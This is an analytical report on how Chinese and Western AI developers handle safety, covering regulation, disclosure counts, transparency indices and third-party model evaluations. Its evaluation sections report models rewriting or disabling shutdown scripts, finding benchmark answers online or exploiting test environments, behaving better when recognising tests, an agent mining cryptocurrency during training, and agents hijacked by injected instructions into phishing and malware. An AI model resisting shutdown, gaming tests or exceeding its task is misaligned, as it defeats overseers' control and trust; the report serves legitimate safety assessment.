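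Like China and unlike California, the EU has developers send most of their safety evidence to a regulator. The two regulators ask about very different things. A company that follows the European code has to analyse whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, while a company that follows GB/T 45654 mainly has to show that its chatbot avoids prohibited content. A rater who can read only published documents will see little of the evidence sent to either regulator. California's decision to make developers publish may partly explain why American companies lead in the domains that depend on documents.

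### More than compliance?

Observers disagree about whether Chinese developers do anything for safety beyond what regulators demand. Concordia thinks China is moving in the right direction. It called the 2024 commitments the strongest collective position Chinese industry had taken so far, though it acknowledged that voluntary promises are inherently limited. As early as spring 2024, it saw growing agreement among the major powers about AI safety.

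Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Asia Society, came to a similar view after the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he argues that foreigners spent too long looking for a single Chinese AI safety institute. He says China has instead built a network in which Shanghai AI Lab develops the technical tests and institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for. He also sees a weakness in this network, because Shanghai AI Lab builds models and may also evaluate its competitors' models, and there is little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release.

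Alvin Wang Graylin attended the same conference and contributed to the same publication, but formed a much less favourable impression of the companies. He writes that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as "a compliance obligation rather than an independent research priority". Loss of control is largely absent from their priorities, and they already find the rules burdensome. His contacts close to the regulators described safety as a matter of security and information control. Several people told him that American limits on chip exports make safety worse, because a company short of computing power is more likely to skimp on testing. This is plausible, but companies that want more chips also have a motive to say it.

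Other sceptics question what "safety" means in China. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, argues that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from that of Western researchers. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that technical standards for generative AI increasingly contain political requirements. If these critics are right, a Chinese company's heavy spending on "safety" could mostly improve its censorship.

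CAICT's own priorities partly support the sceptics. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, CAICT acknowledged in a major report on AI safety that highly advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Many Western researchers would share that estimate, but few Western safety frameworks would give the risk such a low priority.

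Triolo and Graylin disagree partly because they describe different groups. Triolo writes mostly about institutes, while Graylin's harshest remarks concern companies. Graylin agrees that loss of control is getting more attention at some of the institutes. Both accounts rest on conversations at a conference, so neither can show how common an attitude is across the industry.

Better evidence would come from what developers do without a Chinese rule requiring it. The best example so far is DeepSeek's decision to commission Concordia, because the tests covered biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. But the resulting report's title calls it a "systemic risk assessment", the language of the EU's AI Act, so DeepSeek may have wanted evidence for European regulators or customers. If so, DeepSeek was still complying with a law, though one that covers catastrophic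 risks.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* proposes a stricter test for the Chinese government. It argues that American leaders will not believe Chinese speeches about safety while every frontier developer in China has worse practices than xAI, but that a binding law at least as strong as SB 53 would be a credible signal. The comparison with xAI is now doubtful, because Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI in the summer 2026 Index. The argument about a binding law still holds, since China has not passed one.

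China's refusal to slow down is weaker evidence about its safety practices than it might seem. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Beijing's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". But President Trump also opposed restraint, and the two governments agreed that same month to hold talks on the risks and open a channel for reporting incidents. A country that rejects a pause may still require careful testing, though the United States does not require it at the federal level.

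### Concordia's independence

Beijing-based Concordia AI offers consulting on AI safety and governance alongside its research, and DeepSeek was its client when Concordia tested the V4 model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the two agreed the fee in advance, independently of the outcome, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. These are sensible protections, and some of the published results are unflattering to DeepSeek, but an evaluator who is too harsh still may not be hired again.

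That problem may be more serious in China than elsewhere. EconoTimes cites an essay by Nick Corvino, who argues that independent safety researchers there have "basically no money" and that commercial safety providers depend on customers willing to pay. An organisation in Beijing also has to stay on acceptable terms with the government whose policies it describes. Concordia's partnership with Shanghai AI Lab also gives it an interest in how people see China's state-backed research.

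Concordia also promotes cooperation between China and other countries on AI safety, which is easier to argue for if Chinese developers and officials appear to take the dangers seriously. When British officials were debating in 2023 whether to invite China to the first global AI safety summit, Concordia believed they should, and it thought an English-language report was especially important at that moment. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, shared the report with other participants at the summit. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 and briefed staff there.

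Concordia has still reported unwelcome facts. In 2024 it found that Chinese industry associations focused mainly on content and data security, and that research on the inner workings of frontier models was lacking. In 2025 it questioned the mandate and testing abilities of China's new counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. Its newsletters usually separate summaries of documents from Concordia's interpretation, which is marked "Implications". Readers who distrust its optimism can skip those paragraphs and check the summaries against the Chinese originals.

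## Counts of what developers publish about safety

Concordia AI describes what Chinese developers must do about safety and what some of them choose to do, but not how often they publish their test results. SemiAnalysis tried to measure this in an October 2026 study, *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*. It looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found them for 31.

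### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis accepted only specific results for a named model. *Reuters* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ of the Reuters story on the study, quotes the definition, which covers tests of harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities. A company that described its safety training only in general terms got no credit. A single toxicity score counted as much as a long report on biological weapons.

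| | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result published for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| – at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| – after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Most of these totals come from China Economic Review, but the count of late results comes from *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. Six of the 31 results are in neither the launch group nor the late group, perhaps because SemiAnalysis could not date them. Another 13 releases had no qualifying result but were not classed as lacking any disclosure, so their developers may have said something about safety that was too vague to count.

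The late results came a median of 42 days after launch, and the slowest took 349 days. Even 42 days is a long time for an open-weight model because the developer can't recall copies downloaded in the meantime.

Antipov reports that only four of the nine launch documents covered the model's behaviour, and only three reported tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological threats. The document for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a full assessment of such dangers. According to ПРАЙМ, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with published tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is more informative than the 3.6% figure because it does not depend on how many minor models a company has released.

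Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, lack published results in 93% of cases, slightly less often than all releases (94.9%). Antipov cites the 93% figure in calling them the most noticeable gap, but a better reason to worry is that they tend to be more capable, so a missing test matters more.

### What to count as a release

The nine companies averaged 95 releases each in less than six years. The average is so high because SemiAnalysis counts every size and every dated update of a model as a separate release, and it counts a small model from 2021 the same as a 2026 flagship.

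A developer that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest has disclosed results for one release in eight, or 12.5%. A competitor that publishes the same tests for a model with only one size gets 100%. This method especially penalizes developers of open-weight models, who often release many sizes so that people can run them on different machines.

Whether the smaller sizes need their own tests depends on what is being tested. If the largest model can't help someone make a biological weapon, a smaller one trained in the same way probably can't either. Refusals are less predictable, because a smaller model may be easier to jailbreak and an update may change what a model refuses. Counting each release separately is therefore reasonable for tests of refusals but too strict for most tests of dangerous capabilities.

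Grouping the releases into families could change the percentage a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the 857 releases belong to 150 distinct models. The share of models with results would be 21% if the 31 releases with results all belonged to different models, and 7% if they belonged to only ten. The share with results at launch could not exceed 6%, because nine companies produced only nine such releases in more than five years, a very small number however the releases are grouped.

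The same problem affects the comparison between start-ups and large companies. SemiAnalysis found results for 20 of the start-ups' 317 releases (6.3%) and 11 of the large companies' 540 (2.0%), so the start-ups look three times as open. But the large companies are probably Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. If so, they averaged 135 releases each and published results for nearly three, while the five start-ups averaged 63 and published results for four. Much of the apparent difference would then come from the large companies releasing more models.

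The reported totals combine all years and all kinds of model, though a count of 2026 flagships alone would be more useful. Other sources cover only three of the nine companies. Z.ai published safety results with GLM-5.3. The AI Safety Index found nothing from Alibaba or DeepSeek on biological and chemical risks as of June, and Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek's V4 came out in November, after SemiAnalysis had finished counting. DeepSeek's decision to commission the tests was a significant change in its conduct, but counting the assessment as one more late result would have raised the overall share only from 3.6% to 3.7%.

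The count also misses private tests, including the security assessments that companies file with Chinese regulators.

### No equivalent count for American or European developers

According to ПРАЙМ, the Reuters story contrasts the Chinese developers with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which publish tests of dangerous capabilities. But the story gives no equivalent percentage for American or European developers, so the 3.6% figure cannot be used to compare countries.

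American companies would probably score well below 100% by the same method. They also release small models and updates, and the count would start in 2021, two years before any company published a safety framework. The three companies used for comparison are also the top three in the AI Safety Index. A fair count would have to include Meta and xAI, just as the Chinese count includes Baidu and StepFun. For 2026, the American count would also partly measure compliance with California's disclosure law.

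Antipov reports that SemiAnalysis uses the count to argue that Chinese safety rules constrain services already in use more than they constrain the pace of frontier development. The count is reasonable evidence for part of that claim, because it shows that developers have been able to release models in China without publishing safety results.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a better comparison between countries because its researchers apply the same questions to every company. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the index's third edition in December 2025. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored one flagship model from each of thirteen companies, which avoids most of the problems caused by different sizes and snapshots of a model. The drawback is that a company could document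 its flagship well and say nothing about its other models.

The scoring consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, divide them into 34 on the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. Only some of them concern safety. The clearest are the five on risks and the five on mitigations:

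- **Risks:** whether the company lists the risks it considered, publishes its risk tests at release, gives outsiders the code and prompts to repeat them, names any outsiders who tested the model before release, and names those it contracted to evaluate risks.
- **Mitigations:** whether it lists its safeguards, matches them to the risks, shows how well they work, lets outsiders repeat those tests, and describes its protection against theft of the model.

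Another indicator covers risk thresholds, and seven cover monitoring after release, including bug bounties and incident reports. Others cover oversight and whistleblowers. Even with safety defined this broadly, most of the 100 points are for other things, such as water use, the cost of training and the number of users.

| Company | Country | Overall (of 100) | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) | Monitoring (of 7) |
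|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | US | 95 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Writer | US | 72 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | 66 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Anthropic | US | 46 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Google | US | 41 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Amazon | US | 39 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | US | 35 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | US | 31 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Alibaba | China | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | France | 18 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
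| Midjourney | US | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | US | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nine American companies average 43 and the two Chinese companies 29. Most of that gap comes from IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses and aren't in the AI Safety Index. Without them, the American average is 31. The five American companies that the AI Safety Index grades average 33, with scores from 14 to 46. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that American companies score higher on average but also have the two lowest scores. Mistral is again the only company from the European Union.

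The American lead is larger on safety. On the ten indicators for risks and mitigations, the five American companies average 3.6 points and the Chinese companies 1. Anthropic and OpenAI, with 7 points each, account for nearly all of the difference. Google, Meta and xAI average 1.3, and DeepSeek, with 2, scores higher than both Meta and xAI. As in the AI Safety Index, a few American companies score well above a mixed group of American and Chinese ones, but here that group includes Google.

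The overall score is a poor guide to openness about safety. DeepSeek finished only three points behind OpenAI, largely because it disclosed more about computing power and the design of its model. DeepSeek got four of the nine points for computing power and three of the four for basic information about the model, while OpenAI got none in either group. On risks and mitigations, OpenAI scored seven points to DeepSeek's two.

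One indicator, close to what SemiAnalysis counted at launch, is whether a company tested its flagship model's risks before release and published the results when it released the model. Only four of the thirteen companies did so: AI21 Labs and three of the nine American companies, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Neither of the two Chinese companies did, nor did Mistral. If three of the eleven American and Chinese companies had been picked at random, both Chinese companies would have been left out about half the time, so this result is little evidence of a difference between the countries. Most of the American companies failed to publish results on time even for their flagships. Google, one of the three companies in the Reuters contrast, did not get the point for Gemini 2.5.

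### How cooperation and changing questions affect the scores

The Stanford-led team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and only seven agreed. The team searched for the information itself for six others, including Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and the only two Chinese companies scored, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The seven companies that wrote their own reports scored an average of 54, and the other six averaged 25. Companies that cooperate may be more open, but writing a report also gives a company a chance to disclose things for the first time. Z.ai did not reply to the invitation, and Baidu, 01.AI, Microsoft and Nvidia declined.

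All thirteen companies could then dispute their first scores, which rose by almost ten points on average. The average scores of the two Chinese companies and the five American developers differ by about four points, which is less than companies typically gained by responding to the researchers.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues made many of the questions stricter and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, so the fall does not reliably measure growing secrecy. They do identify real reversals, such as AI21 Labs no longer disclosing its energy use. The scores predate California's disclosure law and cover models, such as Claude 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1, that all five American frontier developers and both Chinese companies have since replaced.

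One of the lead authors, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper states that the scores were final by then and that a colleague reviewed his contributions independently.

### What a count shows and what an expert can add

A count is easier to check than a grade. Two team members separately scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4% of them before discussing the rest. Nobody can calculate an agreement rate for the AI Safety Index, because its individual grades are secret. A company that objects to a count can point to a document the counters missed. Counting can also cover hundreds of models and measure delays, whereas a panel could hardly read the documents for 857 releases.

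People counting disclosures can still miss some. The Stanford-led team had an AI agent repeat its searches for the six companies that had not sent reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that the team had found on eight. For Alibaba, the agent and the team each missed something on 16 indicators. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check its findings. If a careful team could miss this much about one flagship model, SemiAnalysis may also have overlooked some disclosures among its 813 blanks, though it would have to have missed dozens to change the overall picture.

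An expert can judge the quality of a published test. GLM-5.3 counts as one of the better Chinese disclosures, and Z.ai delayed releasing its weights. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Yet Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found its safeguards easy to bypass. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but a count of disclosures would miss such a weakness even if every document were accurate.

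An expert can also give more weight to what matters most. IBM's 95 is the highest score ever on the Transparency Index, yet METR does not count IBM among the companies with a framework for severe risks. A reader worried about biological weapons would learn more from Anthropic's 7 out of 10 on risks and mitigations than from its overall 46 out of 100. The reader would still have to read the tests to know whether they were adequate.

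## Tests of Chinese and Western models by Concordia AI and by government bodies

When Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, it reported no results on cyberattack skills, resistance to attackers who try to take over an AI agent, or refusals of dangerous requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, downloaded the model and ran its own tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, but it never refused to develop working attacks on software when the request had no malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

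Outside testers can also check a company's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. But on private programming tasks that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai may have been right about the public benchmarks, but developers can train on those, deliberately or not.

A bad result is more conclusive than a good one, because a model that helps with a dangerous task once can clearly do so, while a model's failure at the task may be due to poor elicitation. Testers try to stop a model from refusing when they measure its capabilities, but leave its safeguards on when they measure how well the safeguards work.

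### Concordia's risk index

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs the same benchmarks on models from 15 developers in several countries, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a capability score, for dangerous knowledge and skills, and a safety score, for behavior such as refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks and being honest. Concordia combines the two into a Risk Index, which rises with the capability score and falls with the safety score.

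The index therefore measures how dangerous a model is more than how careful its developer has been. A company that ignores safety can have a low score because its models are weak, and a careful company's score can rise because its models improve. For example, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform*, which summarises Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, says that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Most of the models with the worst combinations of high capability and low safety were reasoning models.

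That report also compared model families over the previous year. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas, even though they were among the most capable. Risk in the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families rose and then fell in every area except loss of control. Biological risk rose steeply in Tencent's Hunyuan models, and loss-of-control risk rose sharply in xAI's Grok models.

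As in the AI Safety Index, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher than a mixed group of American and Chinese companies. The results are useful confirmation because Concordia tested the models instead of reading company documents, and because an organisation in Beijing has no obvious reason to favour two American companies. But the models are more than a year old, and their developers have since replaced most of them.

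The choice of benchmark greatly affects how careful a developer appears in such tests. Concordia used two sets of harmful biology questions to see how often models refused. On one set, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the questions, but only 15% did on the other. Resistance to jailbreaks also varied. Although 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100, only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently.

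Concordia reported that the highest Risk Index of any model so far had risen over the year by between 17% (chemical risks) and 50% (loss of control). This maximum can never fall, and a single risky model can raise it. The increase is a reasonable warning about the most dangerous models available, but it does not show that the typical developer became less careful.

Two more reports followed in 2026. The first-quarter report, published in May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In August, Concordia announced that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so some of the rise may come from the new version. The two findings are compatible because a model's risk index can rise if its capabilities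 grow faster than its safeguards improve. Both findings concern frontier models in general, so the 2025 results for separate model families remain more useful for comparing American and Chinese developers.

### The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The assessment that DeepSeek commissioned covers a single company in much more detail. Concordia AI tested the August 2026 version of V4 Pro against the April version, two other Chinese models (Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3) and one American model (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol).

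| Area | Finding for the August version |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may make certain laboratory problems easier to solve |
| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but less than the strongest models in the comparison |
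| Harmful manipulation | Makes more obvious attempts than the April version; avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but clearly less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long |

V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and best open-weight models in all five areas. Concordia was most concerned about cyberattacks and biology. The most striking loss-of-control result was that, in tests where V4 Pro could prevent its own shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

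The model's safeguards were weaker than one might expect from its modest capabilities. When Concordia used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Adding guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In at least one area, the guardrails probably made up less than half of the loss, since the smallest fall was about 40 points.

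Concordia found that V4 Pro with guardrails was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but that it broke safety rules much more often without them. For a closed model, the score with guardrails is the relevant one, because the developer's servers apply them to every user. V4 Pro is open-weight, so whoever runs a copy decides whether to add guardrails. A hospital may well add them, but a criminal has no reason to. The score without guardrails therefore better reflects how the model would behave for the people most likely to misuse it.

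Even that score may be too favourable, because Concordia judged only the model's answers to requests, and anyone who downloads the model can also change it. CAISI likewise calls its own tests of GLM-5.2 a lower bound because they measure only how easily people could misuse the model through prompts. V4 Pro is less capable than its competitors, but Concordia warns that this does not necessarily make it less risky to deploy.

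### A test the developer paid for

DeepSeek had no veto and the fee was agreed in advance, which rules out the most obvious ways of influencing a result. A client can still influence a test by waiting until it has a model that it expects to do well. Concordia judged the August version much safer than the April one. Its results for the April version appeared only as a comparison, seven months after that model's release.

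The assessment was also of limited use to users because it came out more than three months after the August version, when anyone who wanted the model could already have downloaded it. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent had two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release. External testing is more useful at that stage because the developer can still fix or withhold the model.

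Tests that DeepSeek did not pay for offer some check on Concordia's findings. FAR.AI, an American research group, had already called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas, according to Stan. In October, Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Like Concordia, it found improvement on earlier versions but also serious weaknesses. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

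The 39% is close to Concordia's 40%, but the models and tests were different, so the match may be a coincidence. It matters more that Fangcun, which DeepSeek did not pay, reached a similar overall judgement, because this makes it less likely that Concordia was lenient with its client. However, Fangcun has interests of its own, since it also works with Tencent, a competitor of DeepSeek.

### The American government's evaluations

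CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 public and private benchmarks. Much of the evaluation concerned performance, price and popularity, which have little to do with safety.

The DeepSeek models did poorly on CAISI's security tests. CAISI built agents on the models and tested whether an attacker's instructions could divert them from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents based on American frontier models. In simulations, the diverted agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In a separate test with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the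 American models.

The 94% figure is more informative about severe misuse than the 12-fold figure, which is the best known. A model that complies with malicious requests can endanger anyone, whereas an agent that obeys an attacker mainly endangers the person using it. The 12-fold figure also doesn't show how common the problem is, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

Not all Chinese models were this vulnerable. The following summer, none of the public attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2, a different Chinese company's model, succeeded in taking over an agent. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. It also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models in the test.

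The American models in these comparisons come only from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest grades in the AI Safety Index. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse than theirs, but its results don't show how DeepSeek compares with xAI or Meta. Concordia's results for Grok suggest that a wider sample of American models would do worse.

### Capabilities and guardrails in CAISI's later tests

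CAISI's 2026 evaluations measured capabilities in more detail. CAISI (2026) put the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Today reports that this estimate came from nine benchmarks in five areas, and that V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. GLM-5.2 was roughly as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The gap was larger in some fields than in others:

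| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models on science questions but was well behind them on cyberattacks. A general capability ranking can therefore be misleading about a particular danger.

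Kimi K3 came closer to the American models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it jointly in July (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours, but the simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

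Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this test but 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment two weeks earlier. That difference is larger than CAISI's stated margin of error, so it probably comes from how the tests were set up. Gaps of two or three points between models therefore deserve little weight.

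Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so this test cannot show which country's models would have refused more.

CAISI did compare safeguards in its assessment of GLM-5.2, but the comparison was uneven. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any guardrails that Z.ai might add to its service, but tested the American models through their developers' services, with the guardrails on. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

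This comparison gives a fair picture of what an attacker faces, since they would download GLM-5.2 but have to use Claude through Anthropic. It is a less fair measure of how well Z.ai protects its own service. In Concordia's tests, guardrails alone cut V4 Pro's interference with shutdown from 40% to 12%. If guardrails do as much for GLM-5.2, part of the gap that CAISI measured comes from Z.ai's decision to release the weights, not from weaker training.

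### The Chinese government-linked tests

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested 15 open-source coding models in July 2025. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). CAICT looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. It rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

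CAICT published the detailed results that November, and they are more worrying than the overall rating of medium risk. Concordia AI reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to get around their safeguards. When CAICT asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted only 53.7% of the time.

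CAICT named the three companies but not the two high-risk models. If both came from DeepSeek, every DeepSeek model in the test was high risk. If both came from Alibaba, two of its nine models were high risk and none of DeepSeek's were. CAICT presumably did not need to promise anonymity to get access, because anyone could download these models.

CAICT has named a model it tested at least once. ChinAI reports that in a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new kind of content security risk. In another case, CAICT reported that harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model rose 200% under attack, but did not name the model.

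None of the 15 coding models was American, so CAICT's results cannot show whether Chinese models are safer than foreign ones. CAICT says that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Its November report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks. Shanghai AI Lab, which is also state-backed, does cover these risks. For its 2025 analysis, it tested models for seven kinds of frontier risk, including deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added ways to reduce the risks.

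### Where the testers agree, and what each stands to gain

All the testers have interests that could affect their results, but each has also published something that its interests would not lead one to expect:

| Tester | Interest | Result that goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Sells its services to Chinese developers | Its client's model lost 40 to 65 points under attack |
| CAISI | Has a mandate to advance American leadership in AI | No public attack took over GLM-5.2 |
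| CAICT | Works under China's industry ministry and relies on companies to volunteer for its regular rounds | Eleven of 15 Chinese coding models were medium or high risk |

CAISI has the most explicit interest in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and look for security vulnerabilities in adversaries' systems. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the first DeepSeek evaluation showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's own report was more careful. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes its caveat that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". CAISI also declined to call any model superior in general. Its measurements deserve more weight than Lutnick's summary, and the later reports credit Chinese models with real strengths.

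The American and Chinese bodies largely agree on safeguards. Within three months of each other in 2025, CAICT and CAISI both found that the refusals of Chinese open-weight models were easy to get around. Their percentages are not comparable because they used different models and questions, but they had opposite reasons to exaggerate or play down the problem, which makes their agreement more credible. Concordia's findings on V4 Pro suggest that the problem persisted into 2026, at least at DeepSeek. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more favourable, though even that model helped to develop attacks when the request did not sound malicious.

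Concordia and CAISI also agree that DeepSeek's dangerous capabilities are below those of the leading American models. CAICT tested no foreign models, so its results cannot be used to confirm this.

The American and Chinese governments disagree about political content. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, and it later charted a "CCP alignment score" for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Chinese regulators require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese developer that satisfies them on political content is likely to do badly in the American test. Neither result is evidence of how well the developer handles the risks of biological weapons or loss of control.

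### Model tests as evidence about developers

A model's test results depend on more than its developer's care. V4 Pro has weaker dangerous capabilities than competing models because DeepSeek is behind its competitors, not because it chose to hold back. The model's poor resistance to attack could come from neglect, from a lack of money or staff, or from a judgement that safeguards in an open-weight model are not worth much effort because users can remove them. The scores would be the same in each case, even though these explanations reflect very differently on the company.

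Comparing two versions of the same model gives better evidence of a developer's effort. Concordia tested both the April and August versions of V4 Pro and found that safety had improved substantially. The company, its country and its policy on open weights had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that DeepSeek worked on safety. The comparison does not show why it did so, and a developer that had done this work before its first release would show no such improvement.

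A model's behaviour during a test can also make its score misleading. CAISI checked its records of past tests and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved three tasks in a 40-task cybersecurity benchmark by finding the solutions online, and that OpenAI's o3 had done so once. It found no such cases for DeepSeek's R1 models, so this slightly inflated the American scores. Concordia found that V4 Pro also tended to look for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though few of these attempts produced an exact shortcut. Models that recognise a test may also behave better than they would in ordinary use, which makes good results less reliable.

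Outside testers usually see only the models that a company releases or chooses to show them. However thoroughly they test GLM-5.2, they won't learn whether Z.ai tested it before release, who could have stopped the release, or what the company does with more capable models that it still uses only internally. Testing a finished Qwen model would not have revealed that Alibaba's ROME agent started mining cryptocurrency during training.

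## Whether the grades match what developers did afterwards

The Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades can be checked against what developers have done in the six months since, without relying on its own sources.

### What a good rating should predict

If safety grades describe companies' practices accurately, a company with a high grade should be more likely than one with a low grade to find dangerous behaviour before outsiders do, to tell the public about it, and to delay or change a model because of it. It should also cause less harm than a careless company with an equally capable and popular model.

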